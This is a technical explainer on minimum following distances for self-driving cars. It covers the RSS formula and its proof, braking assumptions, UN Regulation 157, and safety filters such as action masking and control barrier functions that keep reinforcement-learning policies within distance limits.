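The headway is longer than the RSS distance in most slow traffic but shorter above about 16 metres per second. The difference comes from the RSS braking terms, which grow with the square of the speed when the front car can brake harder than the ego vehicle.

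In the overtaking scene, the ego vehicle travels at 10 metres per second, 20 metres behind a car travelling at 5 metres per second. RSS requires a gap of 18.8 metres, which the ego vehicle reaches after about a quarter of a second. It would reach a fixed limit of 10 metres after two seconds, but waiting until then could cause a crash if the front car stopped suddenly.

*ScenePilot* and *Slow Down, Move Over* appear to disagree about whether the RSS distance is longer than necessary. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) expresses the RSS rule as a program that combines continuous motion with discrete decisions, and proves that any smaller starting gap can lead to a collision. *ScenePilot* (2026), which generates dangerous test scenes, finds that in near misses RSS can overestimate the distance needed to avoid a collision.

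Both are right, because the proof concerns the worst case and near misses are usually milder. In the 25-metre-per-second example, an ego vehicle that brakes at 8 m/s² needs only 15.9 metres. It needs 58.2 metres only if it accelerates during its response time and then brakes at no more than 4 m/s².

### Why a car that responds properly never hits the car ahead

RSS pairs the minimum distance with a required behaviour, the "proper response", because a distance alone does not prevent a collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a situation dangerous when the gap is smaller than d_min. From that moment, the ego vehicle's acceleration must not exceed a during the response time ρ. After that, the vehicle must brake at b_r or harder until the gap is safe again. If it stops while the situation is still dangerous, it must stay stopped.

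The proof that this is enough uses induction. It divides a drive on a single-lane road into stretches that each start in a safe situation, and shows that no stretch can contain a collision.

The first stretch starts when the ego vehicle sets off, and the gap is safe then because the rule forbids setting off in a dangerous situation. If the gap is safe at some later moment and the situation never becomes dangerous after that, no collision can occur, because the gap would have to fall below d_min before reaching zero.

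If the situation becomes dangerous, the gap at that instant equals d_min. This is exactly enough for the ego vehicle to respond and stop, even if the front car brakes at b_f until it stops. If the front car brakes less, it is further ahead at every moment, so the gap is still sufficient. The dangerous period therefore ends without a collision, either because the gap becomes safe or because the ego vehicle has stopped, in which case it waits for a safe gap before moving off. Either way, the ego vehicle continues from a safe gap, and the same argument applies again.

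The proof guarantees that the cars do not collide at any step, which is weaker than the constraint dᵢ(t) ≥ d_min. Even an ego vehicle that responds correctly can fall below the RSS distance whenever the car ahead brakes, and in the worst case the gap shrinks to zero. The RSS distance is the shortest gap at which the ego vehicle can start its response and still be sure of stopping in time. Barrier functions built on such distances apply this idea by limiting how fast a car may approach the edge of its safe set.

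*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of the method, adds that proper responses ensure safety but can be quite harsh, and can be poor for comfort and fuel consumption. It is normally better for a driving system to slow down before it reaches the limit.

RSS handles each surrounding car separately, because considering every combination of their movements would quickly become too slow. The response to each car sets an upper limit on the ego vehicle's acceleration, and the ego vehicle obeys the lowest limit. If a car merging from the side means that the ego vehicle may not accelerate, and the car ahead means that it must brake at 4 m/s², then braking at 4 m/s² satisfies both limits.

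Checking each pair of cars separately works on a single road because the limits never require opposite actions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that this could fail if a car also had to speed up when another approached quickly from behind. It might then have to accelerate for the car behind and brake for the car in front. Junctions and merging roads can create such contradictions because two cars there follow routes with different shapes, so RSS needs additional right-of-way rules there.

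### How hard might the front car brake?

The proof's guarantee applies only if the front car never brakes harder than b_f and never reverses. The ego vehicle must also respond within ρ, always be able to brake at b_r, and have accurate values for the gap and both speeds.

The value of b_f is the hardest to choose, because the ego vehicle cannot measure how hard the car ahead can brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between soundness and usefulness. A high value allows for harder braking by the car ahead, but makes the ego vehicle keep so far back that it obstructs traffic. The following table shows this for both cars at 25 metres per second, with the other values as before. The last column gives the number of five-metre cars that could pass along one lane in an hour if all kept exactly this gap.

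| Front car's maximum braking (m/s²) | Required gap (m) | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 45.2 | 1,790 |
| 8 | 58.2 | 1,420 |
| 9.8 | 65.4 | 1,280 |
| No limit | 97.3 | 880 |

If the front car's braking had no limit, the car could stop instantly, so the ego vehicle would have to treat every moving car as a stationary obstacle. The lane would then carry half as much traffic as it could with the lowest braking limit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the parameters, because these values determine what drivers may assume about one another.

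Koopman and colleagues explain why no assumed maximum for a vehicle's braking is completely safe. Most vehicles are not designed to brake harder than 1 g, about 9.8 metres per second squared, but some on public roads probably can. New tyres or upgraded brakes can improve a car's braking after it leaves the factory. A manufacturer could cap its cars' braking to make them more predictable, but they would then take longer to stop in other emergencies.

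The ego vehicle's braking is also uncertain. Koopman and colleagues list overheated or wet brakes, worn parts and cold tyres among the things that can weaken it. A downhill slope reduces it further, and in a tight bend the tyres use part of their grip to turn the car, leaving less for braking. If b_r is 4 in the calculation but only 3 on the road, the required gap in the main example is 86.4 metres instead of 58.2.

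A gap long enough for the worst conditions would be safe everywhere, but the gap needed on an icy hill is far longer than necessary on a dry, flat road. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the conditions in which a car may operate into many small sets, each with its own strict limits. An engineer can then prove that the distance is safe within each set. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has correctly identified the set it is in.

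*VLM-CASE* (2026) adjusts the distance continuously instead. The ego vehicle's assumed braking is the smaller of its mechanical limit and μg, where μ is the friction of the road surface and g is the acceleration due to gravity. On a slippery surface with μ = 0.3, the assumed braking is about 2.9 metres per second squared, and the required gap in the main example grows to about 89 metres. The front car's assumed braking stays the same, in case that car has better grip.

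*VLM-CASE* also adds a margin for poor visibility:

(d₀ + τv)(1 − o)^α

Here o measures how well the car can observe the road ahead, from 0 to 1, d₀ is a fixed distance, τ is a time, and α is a number above 0 and at most 1. With perfect visibility, the margin is zero. As visibility worsens, it grows towards d₀ + τv, so a fast car adds more distance than a slow one. This makes the gap more realistic but also dependent on perception software, which can misjudge the road surface or visibility.

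### When the rear car brakes harder

The formula has a known gap. It compares where the two cars come to rest, and ignores whether they touch on the way.

Suppose the ego vehicle travels at 30 metres per second behind a car travelling at 20 metres per second. The ego vehicle responds in half a second without accelerating and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared, while the front car brakes at 4 metres per second squared. The ego vehicle stops after 71.25 metres and the front car after 50, so the formula gives a minimum distance of 21.25 metres.

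During the response time, however, the gap shrinks by 5.5 metres, and by the end of it the ego vehicle is closing on the front car at 12 metres per second. The ego vehicle then slows faster than the front car, so the closing speed falls by 4 metres per second every second. It reaches zero after three seconds, during which the gap shrinks by another 18 metres. The ego vehicle therefore needs an initial gap of 23.5 metres. With only 21.25 metres, it hits the front car about 2.4 seconds after that car starts to brake, at a relative speed of about 4 metres per second.

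The proof of the original formula assumes that the rear car brakes less hard than the front one. Then, once the two speeds match, the front car becomes the slower one and the gap keeps shrinking until both cars stop, so the smallest gap is the final one. If the rear car brakes harder, the gap starts to grow once the speeds match, so the smallest gap occurs while both cars are still moving.

Koopman and colleagues found the problem when they modelled the braking process, and derived a correction. The closing speed at the end of the response time is

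w = v_r − v_f + (a + b_f)ρ

and the gap that the ego vehicle needs to avoid contact while both cars are moving is

(v_r − v_f)ρ + ½(a + b_f)ρ² + w²/(2(b_r − b_f))

The required distance is the larger of this value and the original d_min. The correction applies when the ego vehicle is the faster car at the end of its response time, can brake harder than the front car, and matches the front car's speed while both are still moving. If the front car stops before their speeds match, the gap shrinks until the ego vehicle stops too, so the original formula is correct.

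The error can also occur at equal speeds. If both cars travel at 25 metres per second and the other values stay the same, the original formula gives a required gap of zero, but the ego vehicle needs one metre. A system that relied on the formula would treat driving bumper to bumper as safe.

The main example avoids this problem because it assumes that the front car brakes at 8 m/s² and the ego vehicle at 4 m/s². The problem can arise if a designer assumes very strong braking for the ego vehicle, or weaker braking for a lorry ahead.

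*Vision Zero* (2019) generalises the definition by replacing constant braking with a braking profile, which specifies a car's speed at every future moment. A gap is safe if the two cars can follow their profiles to a full stop without colliding. In *Towards a Complete Safety Framework for Longitudinal Driving* (2022), Sidorenko, Fedorov and colleagues calculate safe distances for any ego-vehicle controller, including cases where the ego vehicle brakes harder than the car ahead. If the real controller is too complicated to analyse, they replace it with a simpler bound on its behaviour. The guarantee still holds for the real controller, but the required distance is longer.

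### Sideways distance and cut-ins

Cars in neighbouring lanes often drive side by side, so a rule requiring 58 metres of clearance in every direction would make motorways unusable. Under RSS, a situation is dangerous only if the cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways.

The sideways distance follows the same reasoning as the lengthwise one. Both cars may accelerate towards each other during the response time, and then both brake sideways. They must end up at least a small margin μ apart (a distance, not a friction coefficient), because cars always sway slightly within their lanes. Suppose the response time is 0.5 seconds, sideways acceleration is at most 0.2 metres per second squared, and sideways braking is at least 0.8. If a neighbouring car drifts towards the ego vehicle at 0.5 metres per second while the ego vehicle holds its line, the required distance is 0.53 metres plus μ.

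The driver who has to respond depends on which distance became unsafe last. When one car follows another, the sideways distance is already unsafe, so the lengthwise distance is the last to become unsafe and the rear car must brake. When two cars are side by side, the lengthwise distance is already unsafe. If one car then moves toward the other and makes the sideways distance unsafe, it must stop moving sideways.

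The proof for a single lane does not cover cut-ins, because it needs the gap to shrink gradually through d_min, and a car that cuts in can reduce the gap from 60 metres to 5 in a moment. RSS does not blame the ego vehicle for a collision caused by a reckless cut-in. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* compares this exemption to excusing a driver who is hit by a comet.

If the other driver does not respond properly, RSS still requires the ego vehicle to make an evasive manoeuvre whenever it can do so without breaking its obligations to other road users. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collisions occur on a multi-lane road if every car follows the rules. When some do not, the method guarantees only that the ego vehicle will not cause an accident, and it could still be involved in one.

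### Distances in law and technical standards

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets following distances for automated lane keeping systems, which control a car's speed and steering without continuous input from the driver. These systems may operate only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. The current series of amendments, in force since January 2023, allows speeds of up to 130 kilometres per hour.

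For speeds up to 60 kilometres per hour, the regulation uses a time headway that increases with speed. Cars must leave 1.0 second (2.0 metres) at 7.2 kilometres per hour, 1.3 seconds (10.8 metres) at 30 and 1.6 seconds (26.7 metres) at 60. Buses and heavier goods vehicles must leave 2.4 seconds (40 metres) at 60 kilometres per hour. A moving car must always leave at least 2 metres.

Above 60 kilometres per hour, the system must follow the rules of the country where it is driving. The Official Journal of the European Union's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) contains the same table for cars, and the table covered the system's whole speed range because the original regulation limited the system to 60 kilometres per hour. The rule changes at that speed because later amendments raised the system's maximum speed without extending the table.

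National rules can be much less precise. According to CEDR, the association of European road directors, German law requires drivers to keep enough distance to stop if the car in front brakes, but gives no exact figure for cars. German driving instructors teach a two-second rule of thumb, which gives 50 metres at 25 metres per second. Lorries must generally keep more than 50 metres apart on motorways when travelling above 50 kilometres per hour.

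The United Nations figures and the formula are easiest to compare at 60 kilometres per hour, when both cars travel at the same speed. The RSS rows use the earlier values unless stated otherwise.

| Rule | Required gap at 60 km/h (m) |
|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157, cars | 26.7 |
| 1.8-second headway | 30.0 |
| RSS, own braking 4 m/s² | 30.2 |
| RSS, own braking 6 m/s² | 17.2 |
| RSS, own braking 4 m/s², response time 1 second | 43.9 |

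The legal minimum equals the RSS distance for an ego vehicle that brakes at about 4.4 metres per second squared. It is therefore reasonable for a car that responds quickly, but too short for one that takes a second to respond and then brakes gently.

Besides keeping the distances in the regulation's table, the system must avoid hitting a car ahead that brakes as hard as it can, unless that car has just cut in and left less than the minimum gap. A vehicle that responds slowly may therefore need a longer distance than the table states. The system must also be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle, which compensates for using a headway that does not depend on the speed of the car ahead.

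The required following distance does not have to be kept at every time step. If another car cuts in or the car ahead slows down, the system must restore the gap at the next opportunity, but without braking hard unless there is an emergency. Braking hard for every short gap could disturb the traffic behind.

For cut-ins, the regulation has a separate test based on time to collision, the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. The system must avoid a crash if the time to collision is greater than

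v_rel/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where v_rel is the difference in speed between the two cars. The first term represents braking at 6 metres per second squared until the speeds match, and the second allows for a delay. The other car's sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

If the ego vehicle is 10 metres per second faster than the other car, the regulation's threshold is a time to collision of 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. The RSS distance is 83.2 metres when the ego vehicle is travelling at 25 metres per second and the other car at 15. The RSS distance is much longer because it allows for the other car braking hard, while the regulation's test assumes that the other car keeps its speed after cutting in.

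When the ego vehicle changes lanes, it must leave enough room for traffic approaching from behind. In a regular lane change, the system should aim not to make an approaching vehicle slow down. If traffic makes some slowing unavoidable, the approaching vehicle must not have to brake harder than 3 metres per second squared, and the gap must never be shorter than the distance the ego vehicle covers in one second. The calculation assumes that the approaching vehicle starts braking after 0.4 seconds if the ego vehicle's sensors detected that vehicle's full width for at least a second beforehand, and after 1.4 seconds otherwise. An ego vehicle travelling at 25 metres per second therefore needs a gap of at least 45.7 metres in front of a car approaching at 35 metres per second, or 55.7 metres with the longer delay.

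These distances have been stable. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a record of changes to the regulation, mentions no new following distances in the four supplements adopted up to June 2025. It says they cover matters such as data recording, electromagnetic interference and lane changes. A further draft supplement, due for a vote in March 2027, concerns cooperation between national approval authorities, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026).

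The regulation also has a broader standard, which forbids the system to cause any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision and refers to a competent and careful human driver. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) turns this standard into a model driver that brakes gradually as the risk increases, and uses RSS as an additional check. A crash that the model driver would have avoided counts as evidence against the automated system. This approach evaluates how well a car handled a particular conflict, whereas a distance limit can identify a problem before any conflict occurs.

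In June 2026, a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), these rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented safety case and monitoring of vehicles in use than on strict pass/fail tests. How a manufacturer justifies its assumptions about other road users therefore matters more.

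The engineering association IEEE published a standard for those assumptions, IEEE 2846, in 2022. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) describes it as a minimum set of assumptions about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users in common driving situations. It covers pedestrians, cyclists, and both human-driven and computer-driven vehicles. The assumptions concern motion, such as how fast another road user might travel or how hard it might brake. The front car's maximum braking in RSS, b_f, is an assumption of this kind.

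IEEE 2846 identifies what a developer has to consider but does not set numerical limits, so two developers can both follow the standard and still require different gaps. With both cars at 25 metres per second, a developer who assumes that the front car brakes at no more than 6 metres per second squared would require 45.2 metres, and one who allows for 9.8 would require 65.4. A companion document, IEEE 3321, covers how to choose and check values and how to update the assumptions as a situation develops, but IEEE's working group warns that following it does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

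## How a limit can be guaranteed while the system is still learning

An untrained policy picks its actions more or less at random, regardless of the minimum distance the designer has specified. To enforce that distance from the start of training, designers add a safety filter outside the learned policy. The filter checks each proposed action and blocks or changes any that would break the constraint. The policy still learns by trial and error, but the car carries out only actions that satisfy the constraint.

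A safety check must confirm that the car could still brake in time after an action, because a gap can be above the limit and still be too short. Suppose the ego vehicle approaches a stationary car at 10 metres per second, the limit is 2 metres and the brakes deliver 8 metres per second squared. The ego vehicle needs 6.25 metres to stop, so it must start braking while the gap is at least 8.25 metres. At a gap of 9 metres, the policy's next action is to hold speed for an eighth of a second. That would leave a gap of 7.75 metres, almost four times the limit, so a check on the gap alone would allow it. Even if the car then brakes fully, it breaks the limit about 0.9 seconds later and stops 1.5 metres from the obstacle. The violation became unavoidable while the car was holding its speed, when the gap fell below 8.25 metres.

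The filter therefore has to keep the car inside the safe set, where it can still avoid every future violation. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a test. An action passes only if every state it could lead to satisfies the constraint and offers at least one further action that passes the same test. If the car starts in a state with a passing action and always takes a passing action, it will have one available in every state it reaches until the end of the drive.

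The test covers more outcomes than can really occur, so it never accepts an unsafe action, though it may reject a safe one. Taken literally, the test would also have to cover the whole drive. Practical filters check only as far as a situation already known to be safe, such as standing still at a sufficient distance.

### Removing unsafe choices from a list

If the policy chooses from a short list of actions, the filter can test every action before each decision and delete those that fail. Researchers call this action masking.

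In the overtaking scene, the ego vehicle is travelling at 10 metres per second behind a car travelling at 5, and in this example the gap has shrunk to 13.5 metres. The limit is again 2 metres. The ego vehicle brakes at 4 metres per second squared, and the car ahead might brake at 8. If the ego vehicle slows down now, it covers 12.5 metres before it stops, while the car ahead covers at least 1.6. It therefore needs a gap of 12.9 metres to keep the 2-metre distance, so "slow down" passes. Holding speed for one more step raises the requirement by 1.25 metres to 14.2, so "hold speed" fails, and "speed up" fails by more. The ego vehicle can't move left because another car is approaching from behind in that lane, and there is no lane to the right. The filter therefore deletes four of the five actions, leaving only "slow down".

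The system can still explore at random under a mask, because it chooses from the shortened list. With a gap of 30 metres, the policy could still try speeding up and learn from the result.

*Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, 2024) applies masking to city junctions. The system chooses from 63 driving actions, which combine three lane choices, three directions at the junction and seven accelerations between −4 and 4 metres per second squared. A conventional planner turns the chosen action into a path. The filter checks distances to cars in the current and target lanes, and it lets the car enter a junction only if no other road user could occupy the area that the car's path crosses. If no action passes, a separate planner stops the car outside the junction or, if the car is already inside, drives it out as fast as possible.

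The designer has to supply the complete list of actions, a model of how the car carries out each one, and limits on what other road users may do. The filter also has to test every action on the list, including those the policy would never choose. Krasowski notes that testing every action is often feasible only when the list is finite.

### Limiting the approach with a barrier function

A policy that outputs an acceleration as a number has no list to shorten. In this case the filter can use a barrier function, a number h that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, use one for adaptive cruise control, with a required headway of 1.8 seconds:

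h = gap − 1.8 × speed

Suppose the ego vehicle travels at 25 metres per second, 50 metres behind a car travelling at 20. The required gap is 45 metres, so h is 5 metres. The filter limits how fast h may fall:

rate of change of h ≥ −κh

The designer chooses the rate κ, which is 0.5 per second here. With 5 metres to spare, h may fall by at most 2.5 metres per second. The permitted rate shrinks as h shrinks, so h can approach zero but not cross it. After two seconds, at least 1.8 of the 5 metres must remain.

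The next step is to find which accelerations satisfy the condition. The gap is shrinking by 5 metres every second. The required gap changes by 1.8 times the ego vehicle's acceleration, a. The condition is therefore

−5 − 1.8a ≥ −2.5

which means that a must be −1.39 metres per second squared or lower. If the policy requests an acceleration of +1, the filter overrules it and brakes at 1.39. If the policy requests −3, the filter leaves the request alone.

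The filter finds its answer with a small optimisation. It minimises

(a − a_requested)²

subject to the barrier condition and the limits of the engine and brakes. With a single acceleration, the answer is the nearest permitted value. When the policy also controls the steering, or several cars are close, each requirement adds an inequality, and the program looks for the smallest change that satisfies all of them. Such a program has a squared quantity to minimise and linear constraints, so a computer can solve it very quickly. Ames and colleagues cite earlier work that ran such controllers 200 to 1,000 times a second on a walking robot and on scale-model cars.

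Earlier barrier methods did not let h fall at all. In the example, that rule would require braking at 2.78 metres per second squared, even if the slower car were 500 metres away. Ames and colleagues relaxed the rule so that it restricts the car only near the edge of the set. With κ = 0.5 and a gap of 100 metres, the relaxed rule permits any acceleration up to 12.5 metres per second squared, more than an ordinary car can produce.

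A barrier filter does not need to simulate the future at every step, but the designer must provide a suitable h and equations of motion in which the action enters linearly. *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (Garg, Usevitch and colleagues, 2023) lists finding a valid h for an arbitrary system among the method's main difficulties.

### When the brakes cannot do what the barrier requires

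Now put a stationary car 45 metres ahead of the ego vehicle, which still travels at 25 metres per second. The value of h is exactly zero, so the headway limit still holds. The barrier condition is

−25 − 1.8a ≥ 0

and requires braking at 13.9 metres per second squared. This is beyond the grip of ordinary tyres, which give out at about 9.8 on a dry road. The optimisation has no solution, and the proof that h stays positive no longer applies.

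The car can avoid a crash by braking at 8 metres per second squared, which stops it after 39.1 metres, with 5.9 metres to spare. But it cannot keep a headway of 1.8 seconds while braking. The formula for h does not include a braking limit, so h is zero or positive in some situations outside the safe set.

A barrier is feasible if, in every situation where h is zero or positive, some action within the ego vehicle's physical limits satisfies the condition. When h is zero and the brakes can deliver 8 metres per second squared, the headway barrier's condition can be met only if the ego vehicle is at most 14.4 metres per second faster than the car ahead. Ordinary following rarely involves a larger difference. A designer could therefore test the filter in moving traffic for a long time and discover the fault only when the ego vehicle approached a stationary queue.

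Ames and colleagues correct the fault by building the braking limit into h. They suppose that the ego vehicle brakes as hard as it can, and find the moment at which the headway requirement is hardest to meet. In the example, t seconds after braking starts, the car has used up 25t − 4t² metres of the gap and still needs 1.8 × (25 − 8t) metres of headway. The initial gap must cover the sum of the two:

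45 + 10.6t − 4t²

This peaks at 52.0 metres after 1.3 seconds. The corrected barrier is the gap minus 52.0 metres, so the filter begins full braking at least 7 metres earlier than the simple headway rule would.

The required gap depends heavily on how hard the designer lets the car brake. For passengers' comfort, Ames and colleagues limit braking in their simulation to a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity, about 2.5 metres per second squared. With that limit, the same formula gives a gap of 131 metres. They also give a simpler formula that adds the whole initial headway to the stopping distance. With braking of 8 metres per second squared, it gives a gap of 84 metres instead of 52.

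A fixed minimum distance needs the same care. If h is the gap minus 10 metres, its rate of change is the difference between the two cars' speeds. The brakes change a speed only gradually, so no choice of acceleration can affect that rate at the moment of decision. Beaver (2024), in *Optimal Control Barrier Functions*, derives the largest set of situations from which a car can keep a fixed distance. When the car ahead holds its speed, the ego vehicle may close on it at no more than

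√(2 × braking × spare distance)

With 20 metres to spare and braking of 8 metres per second squared, the highest safe closing speed is 17.9 metres per second. A filter built on this set doesn't change the policy's actions until the car reaches the edge of the set, and then it brakes fully.

Beaver also points out that barriers contain a forecast, even though engineers usually describe them as short-sighted. If the car ahead is braking at 4 metres per second squared, the ego vehicle's braking at 8 reduces the closing speed by only 4 metres per second each second, and the highest safe closing speed falls to 12.6 metres per second. The formula gives the right answer only if the designer makes the right assumption about the car ahead.

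### Reachable sets and a fallback manoeuvre

Some filters explicitly forecast the motion of each nearby vehicle by computing its reachable set, meaning all positions it could occupy within a given time under stated limits on its motion. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared and accelerate at 3 will be between 16 and 21.5 metres further on after one second, and between 24 and 46 metres after two. The set grows so fast that a filter required to keep the self-driving car clear of it for half a minute would block almost every action.

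A fallback manoeuvre solves this problem, because it lets the filter stop looking ahead once the car is at rest. Suppose the ego vehicle travels at 25 metres per second, 50 metres behind the car just described, and can rely on braking at 6 metres per second squared. The limit is 2 metres. The policy proposes to hold its speed for half a second. The filter adds a full stop to the proposal and tests the whole sequence:

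1. The ego vehicle covers 12.5 metres at constant speed and 52.1 metres while braking, 64.6 metres in total.
2. The car ahead covers at least 25 metres, which is how far it travels if it brakes as hard as it can.
3. The manoeuvre therefore needs a gap of 64.6 − 25 + 2 = 41.6 metres. The actual gap is 50, so the filter approves the action and stores the braking part.

If the car ahead keeps its speed, the gap shrinks by 2.5 metres every half-second. The proposal passes again at 47.5, 45 and 42.5 metres, but fails at 40. The car then carries out the stored manoeuvre and brakes, unless the policy proposes something that passes. The manoeuvre is still safe because the test that approved it covered everything the car ahead could have done since. Once the gap is large enough, a new proposal can pass and the car drives on.

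Krasowski's filters use such predictions to decide which actions to mask. A lane change, for example, has to leave a safe distance to the cars ahead and behind in the target lane. A filter can also use the same predictions to test only the action the policy proposes, and replace it if it fails. According to Krasowski and colleagues, when there is too little time to work out the whole set of safe actions, the only feasible option is to replace the action using a fail-safe controller.

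Reachable sets can also be computed backwards, starting from the unsafe situations and finding those from which the car can no longer avoid them. The remaining situations form the safe set, and the filter intervenes when an action would take the car out of it. Other methods do part of the calculation before the drive. The survey by Zhao and colleagues describes one in which the policy chooses among whole trajectories, and the designer has computed in advance which positions the robot could occupy while following each one.

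All these versions need a model of the ego vehicle, limits on how other road users move and, for the forward version, a fallback manoeuvre that the car can always carry out. If the limits allow other road users too wide a range of movement, the filter rejects almost every action. Krasowski gives the example of an urban intersection where the only action the filter can verify is standing still.

### Searching for a safe continuation

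A filter with a single fallback manoeuvre will reject an action if the only safe continuation is a different one, such as braking gently while steering around an obstacle. A predictive filter searches for a continuation instead. At each decision, it plans a sequence of actions over the next few seconds. It chooses the sequence whose first action is closest to the policy's request, provided that

- the sequence obeys the model of the car and the limits of its brakes and steering;
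- the car keeps the required distance from the predicted traffic at every step;
- the sequence ends in a terminal set, a set of situations in which the car can stay safe indefinitely.

The car carries out only the first action, and the filter then plans again.

The terminal set requires each plan to end in a state from which the vehicle can still keep its minimum distance, a condition that the one-second planner of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues lacked. Suppose the ego vehicle travels at 16 metres per second towards an obstacle 30 metres away, with braking of 8 metres per second squared and a minimum distance of 2 metres. After a second at constant speed it would be 14 metres from the obstacle, still outside the limit, but it would need 18 metres to stop without crossing it. A filter that looked one second ahead without a terminal condition would accept this plan. With the condition, the filter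 can still let the policy hold speed for the next eighth of a second, because the vehicle can hold speed for up to 0.75 seconds and then brake in time.

If the traffic has behaved as predicted, the filter will also find a plan at the next decision, because the rest of the old plan is still valid and the terminal set guarantees that the filter can extend it by one more step. If the calculation fails or takes too long, the car can follow the old plan, as it would a stored fallback manoeuvre.

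Krasowski and colleagues present this kind of check as a general way to verify an action. When traffic is uncertain, the sequence must be safe for every state the system could reach, not only the most likely one. A predictive filter therefore needs the same models and limits as a reachable-set check. It also needs a terminal set and enough computing power to solve an optimisation problem at each decision. Changing an action as little as possible requires a measure of how far apart two actions are, which is easy to define for accelerations, but there is no obvious distance between "change lane" and "brake".

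### Learning the dynamics while driving

All these filters need a model of how the car moves, and real models contain errors. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*, add a statistical estimate of the part that the model leaves out. They write the next state as

f(s) + g(s)a + d(s)

where s is the current state and a the action. The functions f and g form a rough model that the designer supplies, and d is the unknown remainder. After each step, the system subtracts the model's prediction from what really happened, which gives one measurement of d.

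A Gaussian process turns these measurements into an estimate. This is a statistical method that predicts a function's value at points where nobody has measured it, together with a margin of error. The margin is wide where there are few measurements nearby and shrinks as data accumulate. The filter assumes that d takes the worst value within the margin and requires that, even so,

next h ≥ (1 − η) × current h

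where η is between 0 and 1 and plays the same part as the rate κ. Suppose that h is 5 metres and η is 0.1, so the next h must be at least 4.5. The model predicts 4.8 for a proposed action, with a margin of 0.4. The worst case is 4.4, and the filter changes the action. When more data have halved the margin, the worst case is 4.6 and the same action passes. The filter thus becomes less restrictive as the system gains experience.

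Cheng and colleagues prove that the car stays in the safe set with probability 1 − δ, where δ depends on the width of the margin. A margin of two standard deviations corresponds to a δ of 5 per cent, so the designer of a self-driving car would need a far wider margin.

The optimisation also includes a slack term, which lets the car break the barrier condition for a very large penalty in the objective, so the program always has a solution. If the brakes are too weak to satisfy the condition, the filter picks the action that violates it least, and the guarantee then covers a larger set in which h may be negative. With η = 0.1 and a slack of 0.2 metres, h may fall to −2 metres. Cheng and colleagues assume that the designer has supplied a valid safe set, and acknowledge that computing one is difficult.

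A filter also complicates learning. If the policy chooses an action that would hit an obstacle and the filter steers around it, the reward results from the filter's action. An algorithm that credits the reward to the policy's action will misjudge how good that action was. Cheng and colleagues therefore train a second neural network to imitate the filter's earlier corrections and add its output to the policy's. Learning is then based on what the car actually did, and the filter needs to correct less over time.

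Cheng and colleagues say that their method ensures safety during learning, but Zhao and colleagues list it in their survey among methods that are safe only after learning has converged. They don't directly state why, but they say that the guarantee depends strongly on known dynamics of the assumed form and on a well-calibrated Gaussian process, meaning one whose margins contain the true value as often as they should. They also say that the method learns the constraint instead of being given it beforehand.

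Zhao and colleagues' survey classes a similar method as safe during training, which supports this reading. That method also uses a Gaussian process, but it learns the model from data collected before training and chooses its safety measure so that a safe action exists in every state. The disagreement over Cheng and colleagues' method is therefore about when its assumptions become credible. Their theorem covers the first training step if the margins are correct at that point, but that is when the system has the least data for setting them.

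### Why some prior knowledge is unavoidable

A better learning algorithm cannot entirely remove the need for assumptions. Zhao and colleagues write in their 2023 paper on state-wise constrained policy optimization that guaranteeing hard safety at every step during training is impossible without prior knowledge of the dynamics. They state this in the introduction without proof, but a simple case shows why it is true.

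A learning system controls a hypothetical car with two pedals, A and B, but does not know which one brakes and which one accelerates. The car is travelling at 10 metres per second, 8.5 metres from a stationary obstacle. With the same brakes and 2-metre limit as at the start of this section, it needs 8.25 metres to stop without violating the limit, so pressing the wrong pedal for an eighth of a second makes a violation unavoidable.

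There are two possible cars, one in which pedal A is the brake and one in which pedal B is. The system's observations are identical in both until it presses a pedal. Whichever pedal it presses first, it breaks the limit in the car where the other pedal is the brake. Choosing at random still gives a failure rate of at least one half in one of the two cars, whatever the probabilities. A larger penalty for violations doesn't help either, because the system has not yet received one.

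The system can learn what the pedals do by trying them on an empty road, but this relies on knowledge it did not get from experience, namely that the road is empty enough for a wrong press to be harmless and that a pedal which brakes there will also brake near an obstacle. Some of the methods that Zhao and colleagues survey formalise this approach. They start with a policy known to be safe in a small region and assume that the dynamics change only gradually from one situation to the next. The system then expands the region as its measurements confirm that neighbouring situations are safe too.

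Prior knowledge can therefore be quite weak, but weaker knowledge gives a weaker guarantee. Zhao and colleagues find that methods with explicit equations of motion can give firm guarantees for particular systems, while methods that learn the dynamics from data usually give only probabilistic guarantees. A simulator that can test an action one step ahead can replace the equations if it reproduces the real system accurately.

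A self-driving car mostly lacks knowledge about other road users. Engineers can measure how the car itself responds to braking. Krasowski observes that a model of the vehicle is often available or can be estimated from recorded drives, but models of other road users are generally harder to obtain because nobody knows how they will move.

### What the proofs assume

Krasowski and colleagues require a conformant model, one whose predictions include everything the real system might do. The model can be much simpler than reality, but it must include every behaviour that affects safety. They say provably safe reinforcement learning cannot be applied without such a model.

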